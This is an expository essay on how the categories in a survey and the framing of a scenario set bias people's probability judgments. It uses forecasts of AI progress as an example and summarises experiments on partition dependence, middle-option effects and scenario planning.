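A simple formula can represent the insufficient adjustment. Suppose a question has *n* categories, of which *k* make up the event of interest. If the person's belief about the event is *p*, and she gives a weight of *w* to equal shares, her answer is

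answer = (1 − w) × p + w × k/n

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a model of this general form to look for ways to reduce partition dependence. The model adds a person's support for an event to a prior belief.

In an invented example, a respondent believes that rapid AI progress by 2030 has a 10% chance, but her answer is a weighted average of that belief, with a weight of 0.7, and an equal split across the survey's categories, with a weight of 0.3. Her belief contributes 7 percentage points however the survey divides up the possibilities. If the survey offers slow, moderate and rapid progress, the equal share for rapid progress is one third, which adds 10 points, and she answers 17%. If the survey also separates stagnation from slow progress, making four categories, the equal share falls to a quarter, which adds 7.5 points, and she answers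 14.5%. If it instead splits rapid progress into two kinds, rapid progress has two of the four categories, which add 15 points, and her two answers for it total 22%.

| Categories offered | Equal share for rapid progress | Answer if w = 0.3 | Answer if w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, moderate, rapid | 1/3 | 17% | 12.3% |
| Stagnation, slow, moderate, rapid | 1/4 | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Slow, moderate, two kinds of rapid | 2/4 | 22% | 14% |

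"Rapid" covers the same futures in all three surveys, so nothing about the world justifies the differences between the respondent's answers, and a coherence check would not detect them. The survey's designer could push the respondent's answer close to 37% by splitting rapid progress into enough categories, or close to 7% by splitting everything else instead.

The pull toward equal shares can also lower the judged probability of a dramatic outcome. A respondent who believed that rapid progress was 60% likely would answer 52% in the three-category survey, because her belief is above the equal share of one third. A larger sample wouldn't remove the bias. If respondents believe on average that rapid progress is 10% likely and all give equal shares a weight of 0.3, their average answer is 17% whether there are fifty of them or five thousand.

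*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* offers a more recent explanation of how much weight people give to equal shares. It proposes that people estimate a probability by imagining possible outcomes and combining them with a prior that treats all the categories alike. In a simplified version, the prior counts as one imagined outcome per category. In a three-category survey, someone who thinks of seven outcomes then has ten in total, three of them from the prior, so the weight on equal shares is 0.3. For someone who thinks of 27, the weight is only 0.1. This fits Fox and Clemen's finding that knowledge weakens the bias. It also makes the bias seem more reasonable, since equal shares are a sensible starting point for a person with little evidence. They become a problem when someone else chose the categories arbitrarily.

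The formula also shows that a pull towards equal shares can't fully explain the fault tree results. The first pruned tree merged four of the original seven categories into one, leaving four categories in all. Students who knew nothing about cars and gave every category an equal share would have lowered their total for the merged causes from 57% to 25%, a drop of 32 percentage points. The actual drop was 33 points. But these students knew something about cars, because they gave the battery five times as large a share as mischief, so the pull towards equal shares alone should have produced a smaller drop. Forgetting the missing causes, or one of the other explanations, must have played a part.

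### Evidence from markets

Markets might remove the bias, because traders can lose money by misjudging a probability and can profit from other people's mistakes, while survey respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly. *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues, 2013) looked for the bias in two laboratory markets and two real ones. Traders in such markets buy claims that pay out if a particular outcome happens. If a claim that pays $10 costs $6.50, the price implies that the outcome has a probability of about 65%.

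In one laboratory market, volunteers traded claims on how many games basketball teams would win in the 2006 NBA playoffs and how many goals national teams would score in that year's football World Cup. Of the two real markets, one was for bets on economic statistics and the other for bets on horse races. Sonnemann and colleagues found evidence of partition dependence in all four markets. They accept that a specialised theory might explain any one of the results, but argue that no alternative explains them all.

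The racing data covered 6.3 million starts from 1992 to 2001. According to Caltech, where Camerer works, bettors thought long shots had better odds when they faced fewer rivals. Any horse has a better chance in a smaller field, so the increase is a bias only to the extent that it exceeds what race results justified. Partition dependence would produce an excess, because each horse's equal share of the probability doubles from 1/12 to 1/6 when the field shrinks from twelve horses to six. The laboratory markets are easier to interpret because the researchers chose the categories. The real markets show that the effect can persist among experienced people with money at stake, so it is harder to dismiss as inattention in surveys.

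If the same holds for AI, the price of a bet that a milestone will arrive between 2028 and 2030 would depend partly on how the market divided up the other years.

### Changing the question

People underestimate the probability of "anything else" when the possibilities it contains aren't listed, so one remedy is to have them think through those possibilities. In a 2012 experiment, 32 men with experience planning searches assigned probabilities in a fictional missing-person case. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left the search area gave a higher probability to the person being outside it than those who first considered possibilities inside it. An AI survey could similarly ask respondents to think about futures its scenarios don't cover before they assign probabilities. However, the experiment doesn't show which planners were more accurate, and a long enough list of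 unlikely exceptions could lead people to give "anything else" too much probability.

Asking only "rapid progress or not?" makes the equal share one half, so this format isn't neutral. The respondent in the invented example would answer 22%, the same as when the survey split rapid progress in two.

A more promising approach is to ask about the same event under several partitions. If the answers differ, the researcher knows that the categories are influencing them. But averaging the answers doesn't remove the bias. The average of 17%, 14.5% and 22% is about 18%, still far from the respondent's belief of 10%, because all three partitions raise her answer.

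In principle, a researcher could use the formula to work out the respondent's belief from her answers. Her answer rose from 17% to 22% when the equal share rose from 1/3 to 1/2. Dividing the 5-point rise by the increase of one sixth, or about 16.7 points, gives a weight of 0.3 on the equal share. The equal share therefore contributed 10 points to her first answer. Dividing the remaining 7 points by 0.7, the weight on her belief, gives a belief of 10%.

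But people round their answers, and this calculation is sensitive to small changes. If she rounded 22% down to 20%, the implied weight would be 0.18 and her belief would be about 13%. If she rounded it up to 25%, the weight would be 0.48 and her belief would be about 2%. She might also remember her first answer and make the second agree with it, which would hide the bias without removing it. Giving the partitions to different groups avoids that problem, but it shows only the average bias, not any one person's belief.

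For quantities such as dates, a survey can avoid categories by asking respondents for a range that they are 98% sure contains the true value. This removes the bias towards equal shares, but people tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Slovic and colleagues report that in experiments with many kinds of people and questions, the true value fell outside such ranges between 20% and 50% of the time, rather than the expected 2%. Respondents asked for ranges would therefore probably seem far surer about the timing of AI progress than they had reason to be.

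## Whether the middle of three options is taken as the normal one

Someone who leans towards equal shares will give each of three scenarios a probability of about a third, wherever it stands in the list. Scenario planners claim instead that readers favour the middle scenario and tend to treat it as the forecast. If they are right, a "moderate" scenario gains credibility simply because it sits between a slower one and a faster one.

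Readers who take the middle scenario as the normal one may be rating it as the most probable of the three, which could well be correct. Or they may be planning as if it were going to happen, which is a mistake even if they rank the three correctly. A person who gives slow, moderate and rapid progress 30%, 40% and 30% thinks moderate progress is the most likely of the three but still has a 60% chance of not happening.

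### What planners say about sets of three

Peter Schwartz, who ran scenario planning at Shell in the 1980s, warned in *The Art of the Long View* (1991) that people new to scenarios will be tempted to identify one of three as the middle or most likely one and use it as a single forecast. *Pitfalls*, a guidance page from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, extends the warning to any odd number of scenarios. McKinsey's *The use and abuse of scenarios* says, "Show three and people always pick the middle one," and recommends at least four, so that people have to discover which way they lean.

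Shell seems to have come nearest to testing this. The company tried sets of four, three and two scenarios, according to a passage from the book *Scenario Planning: Managing for the Future* quoted on the blog Business901. Four encouraged divergent thinking, three led people to expect that one was "the forecast", and two allowed for two very different stories that were not simply good and bad. The passage doesn't explain how Shell reached these conclusions.

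In his 1985 article, Pierre Wack objected instead to scenario sets that merely put numbers on an obvious uncertainty, such as an oil price of $20 or $40 a barrel, because managers could do nothing with them. He also came to think the six scenarios his team presented in 1972 were far too many.

All this advice deserves some weight because it comes from people who have watched many managers use scenarios. McKinsey's author had been building them for 25 years. But none of these people had a comparison group or counted how often managers favored the middle scenario.

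The same McKinsey article also reports that managers who see a range of scenarios tend to choose the one or two closest to present conditions and dismiss the extremes because "they won't happen". When the scenarios are centered on the present, the closest one is also the middle one, so an observer can't tell whether managers chose it because it resembled the present or because it was in the middle. The two habits lead to different choices when the present lies near one end of the range. A reader who thinks today's AI already resembles the slow scenario would choose slow progress if they favor the closest scenario, but moderate progress if they favor the middle one.

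Adding a fourth scenario may not help much either, because if the four run from very bad to very good, readers can still settle on the two inner ones. McKinsey's other suggestion, to build scenarios from at least two independent variables, does more to prevent this, because scenarios that don't lie on a single line have no obvious middle.

### What a range of answers tells people

The best evidence that people read meaning into the middle of a range comes from survey research. In *Response scales*, Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues (1985) asked people how much television they watched each day. Some chose from answers ranging from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and others from answers ranging from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half hours". The first experiment had 132 adults and the second 79 employees.

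Both scales have a boundary at two and a half hours, so the answers can be compared. In the first experiment, 16.2% of people with the low scale said they watched more than that, compared with 37.5% of people with the high scale. People with the low scale also thought the average person watched less. They rated television as more important in their own lives, and in the second experiment they were less satisfied with the variety of their leisure time.

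Schwarz and colleagues concluded that people had inferred the average from the answer options and then compared themselves with it. Someone who watches two hours of television a day is near the top of the low scale and concludes that she watches a lot, but on the high scale she falls in the lowest category and concludes that she watches little. Bless, Bohner and colleagues (1992) explain that people assume the scale reflects what the researcher knows, with usual behaviour in the middle and extreme behaviour at the ends.

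The difference in reported hours could instead arise because people spread themselves over whatever categories they see, as in partition dependence. Each scale offered six answers, but only one on the low scale was above two and a half hours, compared with five on the high scale. This explanation fits the other results less well, since a person who had merely ticked a higher box would have no reason to feel differently about her leisure.

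Klein and colleagues also retested the finding, along with 12 other well-known effects, in laboratories and online. FORRT's *Response Scales*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists their 2014 result as a successful replication, with a difference that chance would produce less than once in a thousand times.

In a later set of experiments, participants judged other people's answers rather than their own, which is closer to what someone reading scenarios does. In *Response scales as frames of reference* (1991), Schwarz and colleagues had participants read how often someone reported a behaviour or a symptom, along with the scale on which that person had answered. Participants drew different conclusions from the same frequency about the person's personality, or about how serious the medical condition was, depending on the range of the scale. Experienced doctors were as likely to be influenced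 as first-year medical students.

So the same value can look ordinary or extreme depending on the values around it, even to people with relevant expertise. But these participants were judging what is normal now, not what will happen. A researcher could also look up how much television people watch, while nobody writing a scenario for 2030 can look up the outcome. Readers may realise this and rely less on the range, but the experiments can't show whether they do.

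### Forecasting with a best case and a worst case

An experiment on sales forecasts suggests that people do not respond to a best case and a worst case by expecting something in between, as they would if they treated the two as ends of a range. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019), 68 business students saw graphs of weekly demand for six phones and tablets and forecast demand for the next week. One group saw only the graphs. A second also read a mildly optimistic and a mildly pessimistic scenario for each product, and a third read strongly optimistic and strongly pessimistic ones. The scenarios had the neutral titles "Scenario A" and "Scenario B".

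The researchers had generated the graphs by adding random noise to a constant demand of 125 units. The best forecast was therefore always 125, and every rise or fall at the end of a graph was meaningless.

| Who forecast | Average distance from 125 |
|---|---|
| Forecasting software | 10.7 units |
| Students with graphs only (23) | 16.9 |
| Students with mild scenarios (23) | 24.3 |
| Students with strong scenarios (22) | 23.4 |

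The scenarios increased the average error by around 40%. They didn't make forecasts too high or too low overall, as they would have if students had simply preferred the optimistic stories.

Goodwin and colleagues attributed the damage to the weight people gave the last point on each graph. People who extrapolate a graph already give its latest value too much weight. Suppose demand averaged 125 but was 150 in the latest week. A forecaster who puts 40% of the weight on the latest week (the weights here are invented) will predict 135. She then reads an optimistic scenario that seems to explain the recent rise and a pessimistic one that seems to contradict it. She discounts the pessimistic one and raises the weight on the latest week to perhaps 60%, which gives 140. If the latest week had been poor, the pessimistic scenario would have misled her in the same way.

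Scenarios are also supposed to make people less sure of their forecasts, but they didn't do so here. Each student stated how confident she was that demand would fall within 5% of her forecast, and the researchers used this to calculate how much variation she expected. Only six of the 408 estimates were too high. The groups with scenarios estimated variation no better than the group without. Students expected roughly the same variation from the noisy products as from the steady ones, although the noisy products actually varied twice as much.

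The researchers left a middle scenario out of this experiment because they wanted to draw attention to the extremes and thought a middle story might attract unwarranted attention. The experiment therefore can't show how readers treat a middle scenario, but it does show that a pair of opposite stories doesn't reliably lead people to a point between them. Its results fit McKinsey's second observation, that people choose the scenario that matches the present. If the same holds for AI, readers would favour the rapid scenario just after an impressive new model and the slow scenario after a disappointing one, though this is a guess based on students forecasting phone sales.

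In an older experiment described by Goodwin and colleagues, Schnaars and Topol (1987) gave forecasters past data along with optimistic, pessimistic and "middle ground" scenarios. The scenarios made people more confident in their forecasts but no more accurate. Schnaars and Topol suggested that readers might fix on one favoured scenario and discount the others, which would explain the extra confidence. If the favourite was usually the middle one, this would match the planners' claim, but we can't tell from confidence alone which scenario people favoured.

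### How "likely" comes to mean "in the middle"

People may also overrate a middle scenario because they call it "likely". Official guidelines tie that word to high probabilities, such as the 66% to 90% used by the UN's climate panel. In *What is a "likely" amount?*, Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022) ran six studies with 2,228 participants to test whether people use the word this way for quantities such as costs.

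In the first study, participants saw a bell-shaped curve of the possible costs of a Norwegian road, with a middle estimate of £110 million. Some filled in the range that experts would call "likely", and others the range that experts would call "most likely". A likely range should be wide because it has to contain most of the probability, while a most likely range can be very narrow. The two ranges were almost the same width, about £45 million. In the original cost calculation, the middle 70% of outcomes covered £70 million, so on a normal curve the middle £45 million would contain only about half of the outcomes.

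Two other groups did not see the curve and learned only that experts considered a cost between £100 million and £120 million likely, or most likely. They judged this range more probable than the first groups judged their own ranges, which were more than twice as wide. The narrow range would contain about 23% of outcomes on the same normal curve.

Later studies in the series gave participants more help, including bars labelled with percentages. People still called central segments likely when their probability was low, but not segments nearer the ends that were equally or more probable. They also overestimated the probability of whatever they had called likely. If a report calls moderate progress "the likely scenario" only because it is more likely than either of the other two, readers could therefore take its probability to be about 70%, the figure people on average attach to the word.

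People also tend to predict the middle outcome when they choose their own words. Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen (2023), in *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes*, showed 114 British adults a chart of how long computer batteries had lasted and another of how much jeans had shrunk in the wash. Participants completed a prediction about each in whatever way seemed natural. Most of the usable predictions named the middle value, which was also the most frequent, and only 15% named an extreme one. Participants also exaggerated the middle value's probability.

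A badly chosen word can also make an extreme outcome seem more likely. In an earlier study that Juanchich and colleagues describe, people chose a sea-level rise of 45 centimetres to complete a sentence about what was "possible". That rise had a frequency of 10% in the data they had seen, but they then estimated its chance at 50%. In later experiments by Juanchich and colleagues, people rated predictions of middle values as more useful and predictions of extreme values as more interesting. If managers drift towards the scenarios that interest them, as Millett observed, they may well move away from the middle one.

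In most of these studies, participants had good reason to favour the middle outcome, because a chart showed them that it was the most common, but they overestimated its probability. A scenario set comes with no such chart. The results therefore explain how readers might overestimate the probability of a middle scenario that they already consider the best guess, but they don't show that its position makes readers consider it the best guess.

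### Choosing the middle without believing in it

Shoppers often favour the middle option. Some who would buy the cheaper of two cameras switch to the more expensive one when the shop adds a third that costs even more. Marketing researchers call this the compromise effect. It is at most indirect support for the planners' claim, because it concerns what people choose to buy, not what they consider normal.

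The camera choices are weak evidence that people take the middle of three scenarios as the normal one, because a purchase expresses a preference rather than a belief about what will happen. The middle camera avoids both the worst quality and the highest price, and it is easy to justify to someone else. Being a good compromise does not make a scenario more probable.

A manager can have good reason to plan for a scenario that she thinks improbable. Suppose she gives slow and rapid progress 45% each and moderate progress 10%. Her company loses nothing if it prepares for the scenario that happens, $1 million if it prepares for an adjacent one, and $4 million if it prepares for the opposite extreme. Preparing for either slow or rapid progress then has an expected loss of $1.9 million (10% of $1 million plus 45% of $4 million). Preparing for moderate progress has an expected loss of $0.9 million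 (90% of $1 million), so she should plan for it although she considers it the least likely of the three.

Managers may choose the middle scenario because they think it is the most likely or because they find it the safest basis for a plan. McKinsey's remark doesn't distinguish between these reasons, and the choice looks the same either way, so even a careful count of such choices would reveal little about managers' probability judgments.

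### When the middle is a reasonable guess

It can be reasonable to take the middle option as typical. Whoever writes the answer options for a question about television presumably knows roughly how much people watch and chooses a range that covers most of them, so a respondent who can't remember her own viewing can learn something from the scale. Readers can learn from a scenario set in the same way if its authors know the subject and placed their scenarios on either side of what they expect.

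Some scenario writers do treat the middle option as the normal one. McKinsey tells planners always to identify the most probable scenario and make it the base case, or at least to offer a "central" one and be clear about how certain it is. When a bank publishes "bull, base and bear" scenarios, the base case is by convention the bank's expectation, and readers are right to take it that way.

The television experiment shows how the same reasoning can go wrong. The researchers assigned the two scales at random, so neither contained any information about how much people watched. Respondents had no way of knowing this, so their inference was sensible. But it gave similar groups different ideas of the average, at least one of which must have been wrong.

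Scenario authors may also include a story for reasons unrelated to its likelihood. In 1973 Wack's team was sure that a disruption in the oil supply was coming, but Shell's managers were enjoying a boom and didn't want to stop expanding. The planners therefore added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years later. They regarded both as illusions, and used them to work out how much Shell would regret preparing for a crisis that didn't arrive. A manager who took the middle of the three dates as the forecast would have expected the five-year delay, but the oil embargo came that autumn.

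The inference also fails when the whole range is too high or too low. A reader might expect that by the end of 2030 AI will be able to finish, unaided, software jobs that take a person two weeks. She then reads a slow scenario in which AI finishes two-week jobs, a moderate one with two-month jobs and a rapid one with year-long jobs. If she takes the middle as normal, her expectation quadruples, and her original view now looks like the pessimistic one. That change would be justified if the authors had left out slower progress because they had evidence against it. But they may only have thought that a slower future would be dull to read about or wouldn't give policymakers anything to prepare for.

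Even experienced people can set ranges that turn out wrong. McKinsey describes an investment bank that in 2001 modelled a 5% fall in revenue as its worst case, which proved far too optimistic. Wack shows a 1978 oil demand forecast by a major company well respected for its work on the future. By 1984, actual demand was far outside the forecast range. When the truth falls outside a range, the middle is a worse guess than the nearer end. Ranges also go out of date. If progress overtakes the slowest scenario a year after publication, later readers still see a middle scenario based on what seemed central when it was written.

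### Moving one scenario from the middle to the end

None of these experiments moved an identical scenario between the middle and the end of a set to see whether its judged probability changed. The study with the doctors did something similar with reports of symptoms, but measured how serious the symptoms seemed. The planners' claim about probability therefore rests on their own experience and on experiments that tested related effects.

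A cheap, direct test would give two groups different sets of three scenarios. In one group's scenarios, the longest job AI can finish by the end of 2030 would take a person two weeks, two months or a year. In the other group's, it would take two months, a year or five years. The two-month scenario would have the same text in both sets, and neither set would use labels such as "slow" or "moderate". Everyone would then estimate the probability that the longest job AI can finish by that date will be one that takes a person between one and six months. If readers favour the middle option, the first group should give the higher estimate. If they only lean towards giving each scenario an equal probability, the two groups should give about the same estimate, because the two-month scenario is one of three in both sets.

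The groups might still differ because readers sensibly trust the authors' choice of range. To check this, the researchers could tell half of each group that a computer picked the three scenarios at random from a longer list. Those readers would have no reason to think the middle scenario reflected anyone's knowledge, so if they still favoured it, its position alone would be the cause.

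## Experts and managers who work through several scenarios

Managers who hire a scenario consultant may spend days on a set of scenarios, compared with the minute or two it takes to read a short one in an experiment. The consultant usually promises that this work will reduce overconfidence by making the managers imagine ways they could be wrong. Researchers have tested versions of this promise on political experts, transport planners and students. The studies measured different things, although people often quote the results as a single finding about whether scenarios improve judgment.

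After working through three scenarios of AI progress, a manager might give rapid progress a higher probability. She might also become less confident and widen the range that she is 90% sure will contain her company's spending on AI. Or she might change a decision, such as signing a one-year software contract instead of a five-year one. Her probabilities, her confidence and her decisions can each change while the others stay the same. For example, she could choose the shorter contract because she has noticed how expensive a mistake would be, without thinking any future more likely than before.

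### Probabilities that added up to 158%

The best-known evidence on probabilities comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent 20 years measuring how accurately political experts forecast events. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he had experts imagine many possible futures for the Japanese economy and for Canada, including ways Canada might break up. Before the exercise, their probabilities added up to about 100%, according to an account of the book on the economics site Econlib (2006). Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%.

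Canada can have only one future, so this total is wrong whatever happened there. Learning alone can't explain it, because an expert who discovers a new way for Canada to break up should raise the probability of a break-up and lower the probability of something else. This is subadditivity again, among people who knew the subject well.

Tetlock's explanation is that the exercise replaces a vague idea of all the ways Canada could fall apart with a series of vivid, believable scenes: Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces hold on to their ties with Ontario, and Alberta considers closer ties with the United States. As people imagine these scenes, "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

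The scenario exercise inflated some experts' probabilities much more than others'. Tetlock divides forecasters into hedgehogs, who explain events with one big theory, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and criticise their own. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that, on Tetlock's measure of accuracy, foxes did better than random guessing and hedgehogs did worse. But the exercise inflated the foxes' probabilities more, and it most affected foxes who specialised in the country concerned. Hedgehogs were less affected because they tended to dismiss any scenario that didn't fit their theory.

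LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, in *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that the effect was stronger for experts than for well-informed people judging outside their field. It was also stronger for scenarios of change than for scenarios of continuity, and it grew as the scenarios became more detailed. The result for experts is surprising because Fox and Clemen had found that people who knew more about a subject were less influenced by how a question divided up the possibilities. One possible reason is that people with few ideas of their own rely most on giving each possibility an equal probability, whereas specialists know enough to make a story convincing, for example by thinking of a reason why Alberta would leave that a novice couldn't.

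Tetlock also showed the experts that their answers were incoherent. Hedgehogs mostly went back to the probabilities they had given before the exercise. Foxes moved towards the relative probabilities they had given after it. An invented example with the same total of 158% shows why this matters:

| Canada's future | Before the exercise | After the exercise | After rescaling to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
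| Stays much as it is | 70% | 74% | 47% |
| Becomes a looser federation | 20% | 52% | 33% |
| Breaks up | 10% | 32% | 20% |

Dividing each of the later answers by 1.58 makes them coherent but doesn't restore the original forecast. The exercise inflated the probabilities of the two changes more than that of the status quo, so after the division the status quo has fallen from 70% to 47%, even though the expert never decided that it had become less likely. A survey form that makes answers total 100% would record only the final column.

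The evidence for a loss of accuracy is weaker, and LeCompte describes it as limited. Econlib reports that experts raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. The foxes' accuracy scores fell, while the hedgehogs' stayed the same. Canada held together, so anyone who had raised the probability of a break-up was bound to score worse. If Quebec had seceded, the same inflated probability might have looked accurate.

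Scenario exercises about the past also gave mixed results. Experts tend to misremember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were. Exercises that focused on the conditions of the time partly corrected these memories. But when experts imagined alternative histories, their probabilities again added up to far more than 100%, and foxes again made the larger errors.

In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) propose keeping scenarios but combining them with explicit judgments of how likely each one is.

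### Using one bias against another

The main defence of scenarios is that they distort judgment in a useful way. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker argues that scenario planning may help people by using one set of biases, such as the conjunction fallacy, to counteract another, such as overconfidence.

Suppose a manager expects a profit margin of 10% next year and is 90% sure that it will be between 8% and 12%. Past results suggest that a sensible range would be 5% to 15%, so hers is too narrow, as such ranges usually are. She then writes one story in which a price war cuts the margin to 4% and another in which a rival's collapse raises it to 16%. Because of the conjunction fallacy, each extreme margin feels more likely once she has imagined a cause for it. She widens her range to between 5% and 14%, which is closer to the sensible range even though a reasoning error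 led her there.

Schoemaker ran two experiments on how scenarios affect the ranges people forecast, and two more on the coherence of people's beliefs. In the experiments on ranges, MBA students made forecasts about strategic issues they chose, such as profit margins or market share. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports that the students' ranges were wider after they had used scenarios. There was no control group, so some of the widening could have come from answering the same question twice.

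The wider ranges don't contradict Tetlock's result, because the two researchers asked for different kinds of answers. A 90% range always leaves 10% outside it, so a vivid story can only spread the probability over more values. When people judge each scenario separately, a vivid story can raise the probability of one scenario without lowering the others, and the total can reach 158%. Wider ranges are therefore not proof that scenarios improve the probabilities people assign to each one.

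The two biases also offset each other only if they are about the same size, and the procedure doesn't ensure this. A forecaster whose range was already about right will end up with one that is too wide. This may be what happened to Tetlock's foxes, who were already less overconfident than the hedgehogs and so had less to correct. The hedgehogs had the most to gain from the exercise, but they dismissed it.

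Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) found the opposite for confidence. They asked psychology undergraduates to forecast things such as the murder rate in Chicago and the world's population five decades ahead. Students who had used one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group that had used none.

Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the disagreement could come from the control group or from Schoemaker's students knowing more about their subjects. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, noticed that participants had to write the alternative scenarios themselves in the studies where these lowered confidence, including Schoemaker's, and that researchers supplied them in the studies where confidence rose, including Kuhn and Sniezek's and the one by Schnaars and Topol. People may find their own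 alternatives more believable and more relevant to their concerns.

If this explanation is right, people who read AI scenarios would be more likely to become surer of their forecasts than less sure, because nearly everyone who encounters these scenarios reads ones that somebody else wrote. But the explanation rests on a handful of studies that also differed in many other ways, and none of them had one group read a set of scenarios while another group wrote its own.

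"Confidence" can also mean two things in these studies: how sure people say they feel, or how narrow a range they give. A student can say she feels confident in her forecast of the world's population and still give a wide range for it. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues explain that Schoemaker, like Kuhn and Sniezek, asked for 90% ranges and treated their width as a sign of how uncertain people felt. A report that scenarios made people "more confident" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which meaning is intended.

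Studies of accuracy have also had conflicting results. Newby-Clark and colleagues cite one study in which generating alternative scenarios made predictions more accurate, one in which it made them less accurate, and two, including Schoemaker's, in which scenarios made no difference.

### Asking for plausible or probable extremes

Planners often describe their scenarios as plausible rather than probable. In a common form of scenario planning, participants choose the two "most extreme, yet still plausible" outcomes of some uncertainty and build stories around them. Advocates believe that asking about plausibility leads people to consider more extreme futures than asking about probability would.

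Derbyshire and colleagues tested this belief during the COVID pandemic with 264 graduates recruited online. Each participant studied diagrams of the causes that could raise or lower two figures, monthly COVID deaths in England and the median UK house price. The diagrams came with the August 2021 figures of 2,989 deaths and £264,244. Participants then gave a high and a low value for each figure some months ahead. The researchers asked one group for "probable" values, another for "plausible" values and a third for "surprising" values.

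| Word in the question | Average house-price range, simple diagram | Average house-price range, complex diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | £66,000 | £85,000 |
| Plausible | £100,000 | £83,000 |
| Surprising | £174,000 | £213,000 |

Asking for surprising values roughly doubled the range, while asking for plausible ones made much less difference. The researchers conclude that people treat "plausible" and "probable" similarly, which is broadly right but slightly overstated. For COVID deaths, the plausible and probable ranges did not differ significantly. For house prices, the plausible ranges were slightly wider overall, but the difference was significant at the usual level only in a one-sided test. The sample was just large enough to detect a medium-sized effect reliably, so the study could have missed a small one.

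The group that had given plausible values also answered a questionnaire about the word "plausible". Their ratings of statements about likelihood formed one cluster, and their ratings of statements about coherent causes and a compelling story formed another. Participants could apparently distinguish a believable story from a likely one, but the distinction had little effect on the numbers they gave.

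A disclaimer that AI scenarios are "plausible, not probable" may therefore have less effect than intended. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because participants chose extremes and did not judge a finished scenario. They also worked alone for about 20 minutes, whereas experts in scenario workshops talk to each other. The results show that "surprising" made people consider more extreme values, but not that those values were more useful or more accurate.

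### Worst cases that people set aside

If imagining any future made it seem more likely, having people imagine things going wrong would reduce excessive optimism. Newby-Clark and colleagues tested this with 81 students, of whom they kept 78. Each student chose an assignment due within three weeks. The researchers randomly asked students to describe in writing the best case for completing it, the worst case, or simply how they would complete it. The students then said when they would finish if their description came true, and when they thought they would actually finish. The researchers phoned after the deadline to find out what had happened.

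| Story | Finish if the story came true | Real forecast | Actual finish | Plausibility (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 2.4 days early | 1.5 days early | 0.5 days late | 7.4 |
| Realistic | 1.4 days early | 1.1 days early | 0.3 days early | 8.6 |
| Worst case | 0.7 days late | 1.4 days early | 0.1 days early | 4.2 |

The worst-case stories had about six problems each, while the realistic stories averaged one problem for every two stories. The students who wrote the worst-case stories described missing the deadline, but then forecast about the same finishing time as everyone else. Across all three groups, no one expected to miss the deadline, but 20% did.

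The students and outside raters both judged the worst cases much less plausible than the other stories, which might have made it reasonable to ignore them, but later experiments make that explanation less convincing. In those experiments, greater plausibility increased the influence of optimistic stories on forecasts, but not of pessimistic ones. People also took pessimistic stories into account when they predicted someone else's finishing time. The researchers conclude that people disregard bad outcomes for their own projects because they don't want to believe in them.

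Adding a story to a scenario set doesn't always move a forecast. Tetlock's experts were mostly judging events they couldn't influence, whereas the students were judging their own work and hoped to finish it on time. Similarly, staff at an AI company might dismiss a story in which their next model arrives late, while outside economists take it seriously, though this is a guess based on experiments with student homework. The students were also forecasting a date, and they could have become less sure of it without changing it.

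### Transport planners and real investments

In 2014, Phadnis and colleagues found only three experiments on whether scenario planning influences managers' judgment, all with students. They ran their own with practitioners, in workshops that helped US agencies plan freight transport. The participants included company owners, transport executives and government planners, whom the agencies had invited for their knowledge.

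Before each workshop, the experts considered a list of investments, such as roads, railways and ports. At a state transport department and an ocean port, they said whether the agency should make each investment, given a 30-year horizon, and how sure they were. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, keeping the mix of organisations similar across groups. Each group spent the morning on its own scenario. Each member used poker chips to vote for the investments most useful in that scenario and to veto wasteful ones, then answered the original questions again. After lunch, everyone learned about all the scenarios and answered once more.

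A single scenario changed many recommendations, or the confidence behind them. At the port, 71% of 404 judgments changed over the morning. Across all investments, 47% of the changed judgments became more favourable and 53% became less favourable. For investments that a group had found useful in its scenario, 63% became more favourable, and for those it had found wasteful, 69% became less favourable.

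The questions were about the next 30 years in general, not the scenario an expert had been given. Since the researchers assigned scenarios randomly, the advice the port received partly depended on which scenario an expert happened to get. The link may be somewhat exaggerated, though, because the same experts' votes determined which investments counted as useful. An expert persuaded by a colleague during the morning would have shifted both her vote and her recommendation in the same direction, whatever the scenario described.

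The experts' average confidence barely changed, from 81.1% at the start of the day to 81.4% after they had seen every scenario. About 70% of the individual judgments at the port had changed, but the increases and decreases in confidence cancelled out. At the state transport department, 55% had changed, again with no significant shift in overall confidence. These results support neither Schoemaker's finding that scenarios reduce confidence nor Kuhn and Sniezek's that they increase it.

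Experts were less likely to change the judgments they were most confident in. After one scenario, about 36% of these judgments changed in each workshop, compared with 56% of all judgments at the transport department and 71% at the port. The scale explains part of this difference, because someone who is already completely certain cannot become more certain. But the pattern also resembles the behaviour of Tetlock's hedgehogs, and it suggests that scenarios may do little to correct the most overconfident experts.

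In a third workshop, at a federal agency, 27 experts chose among strategies for 13 types of infrastructure. From least to most flexible, the strategies ranged from building specific projects to setting aside money for a type of infrastructure without saying what to build. After the experts considered several scenarios, the share of recommendations for specific projects fell from 65% to 50%. The combined share for the two most flexible strategies rose from about 20% to 34%.

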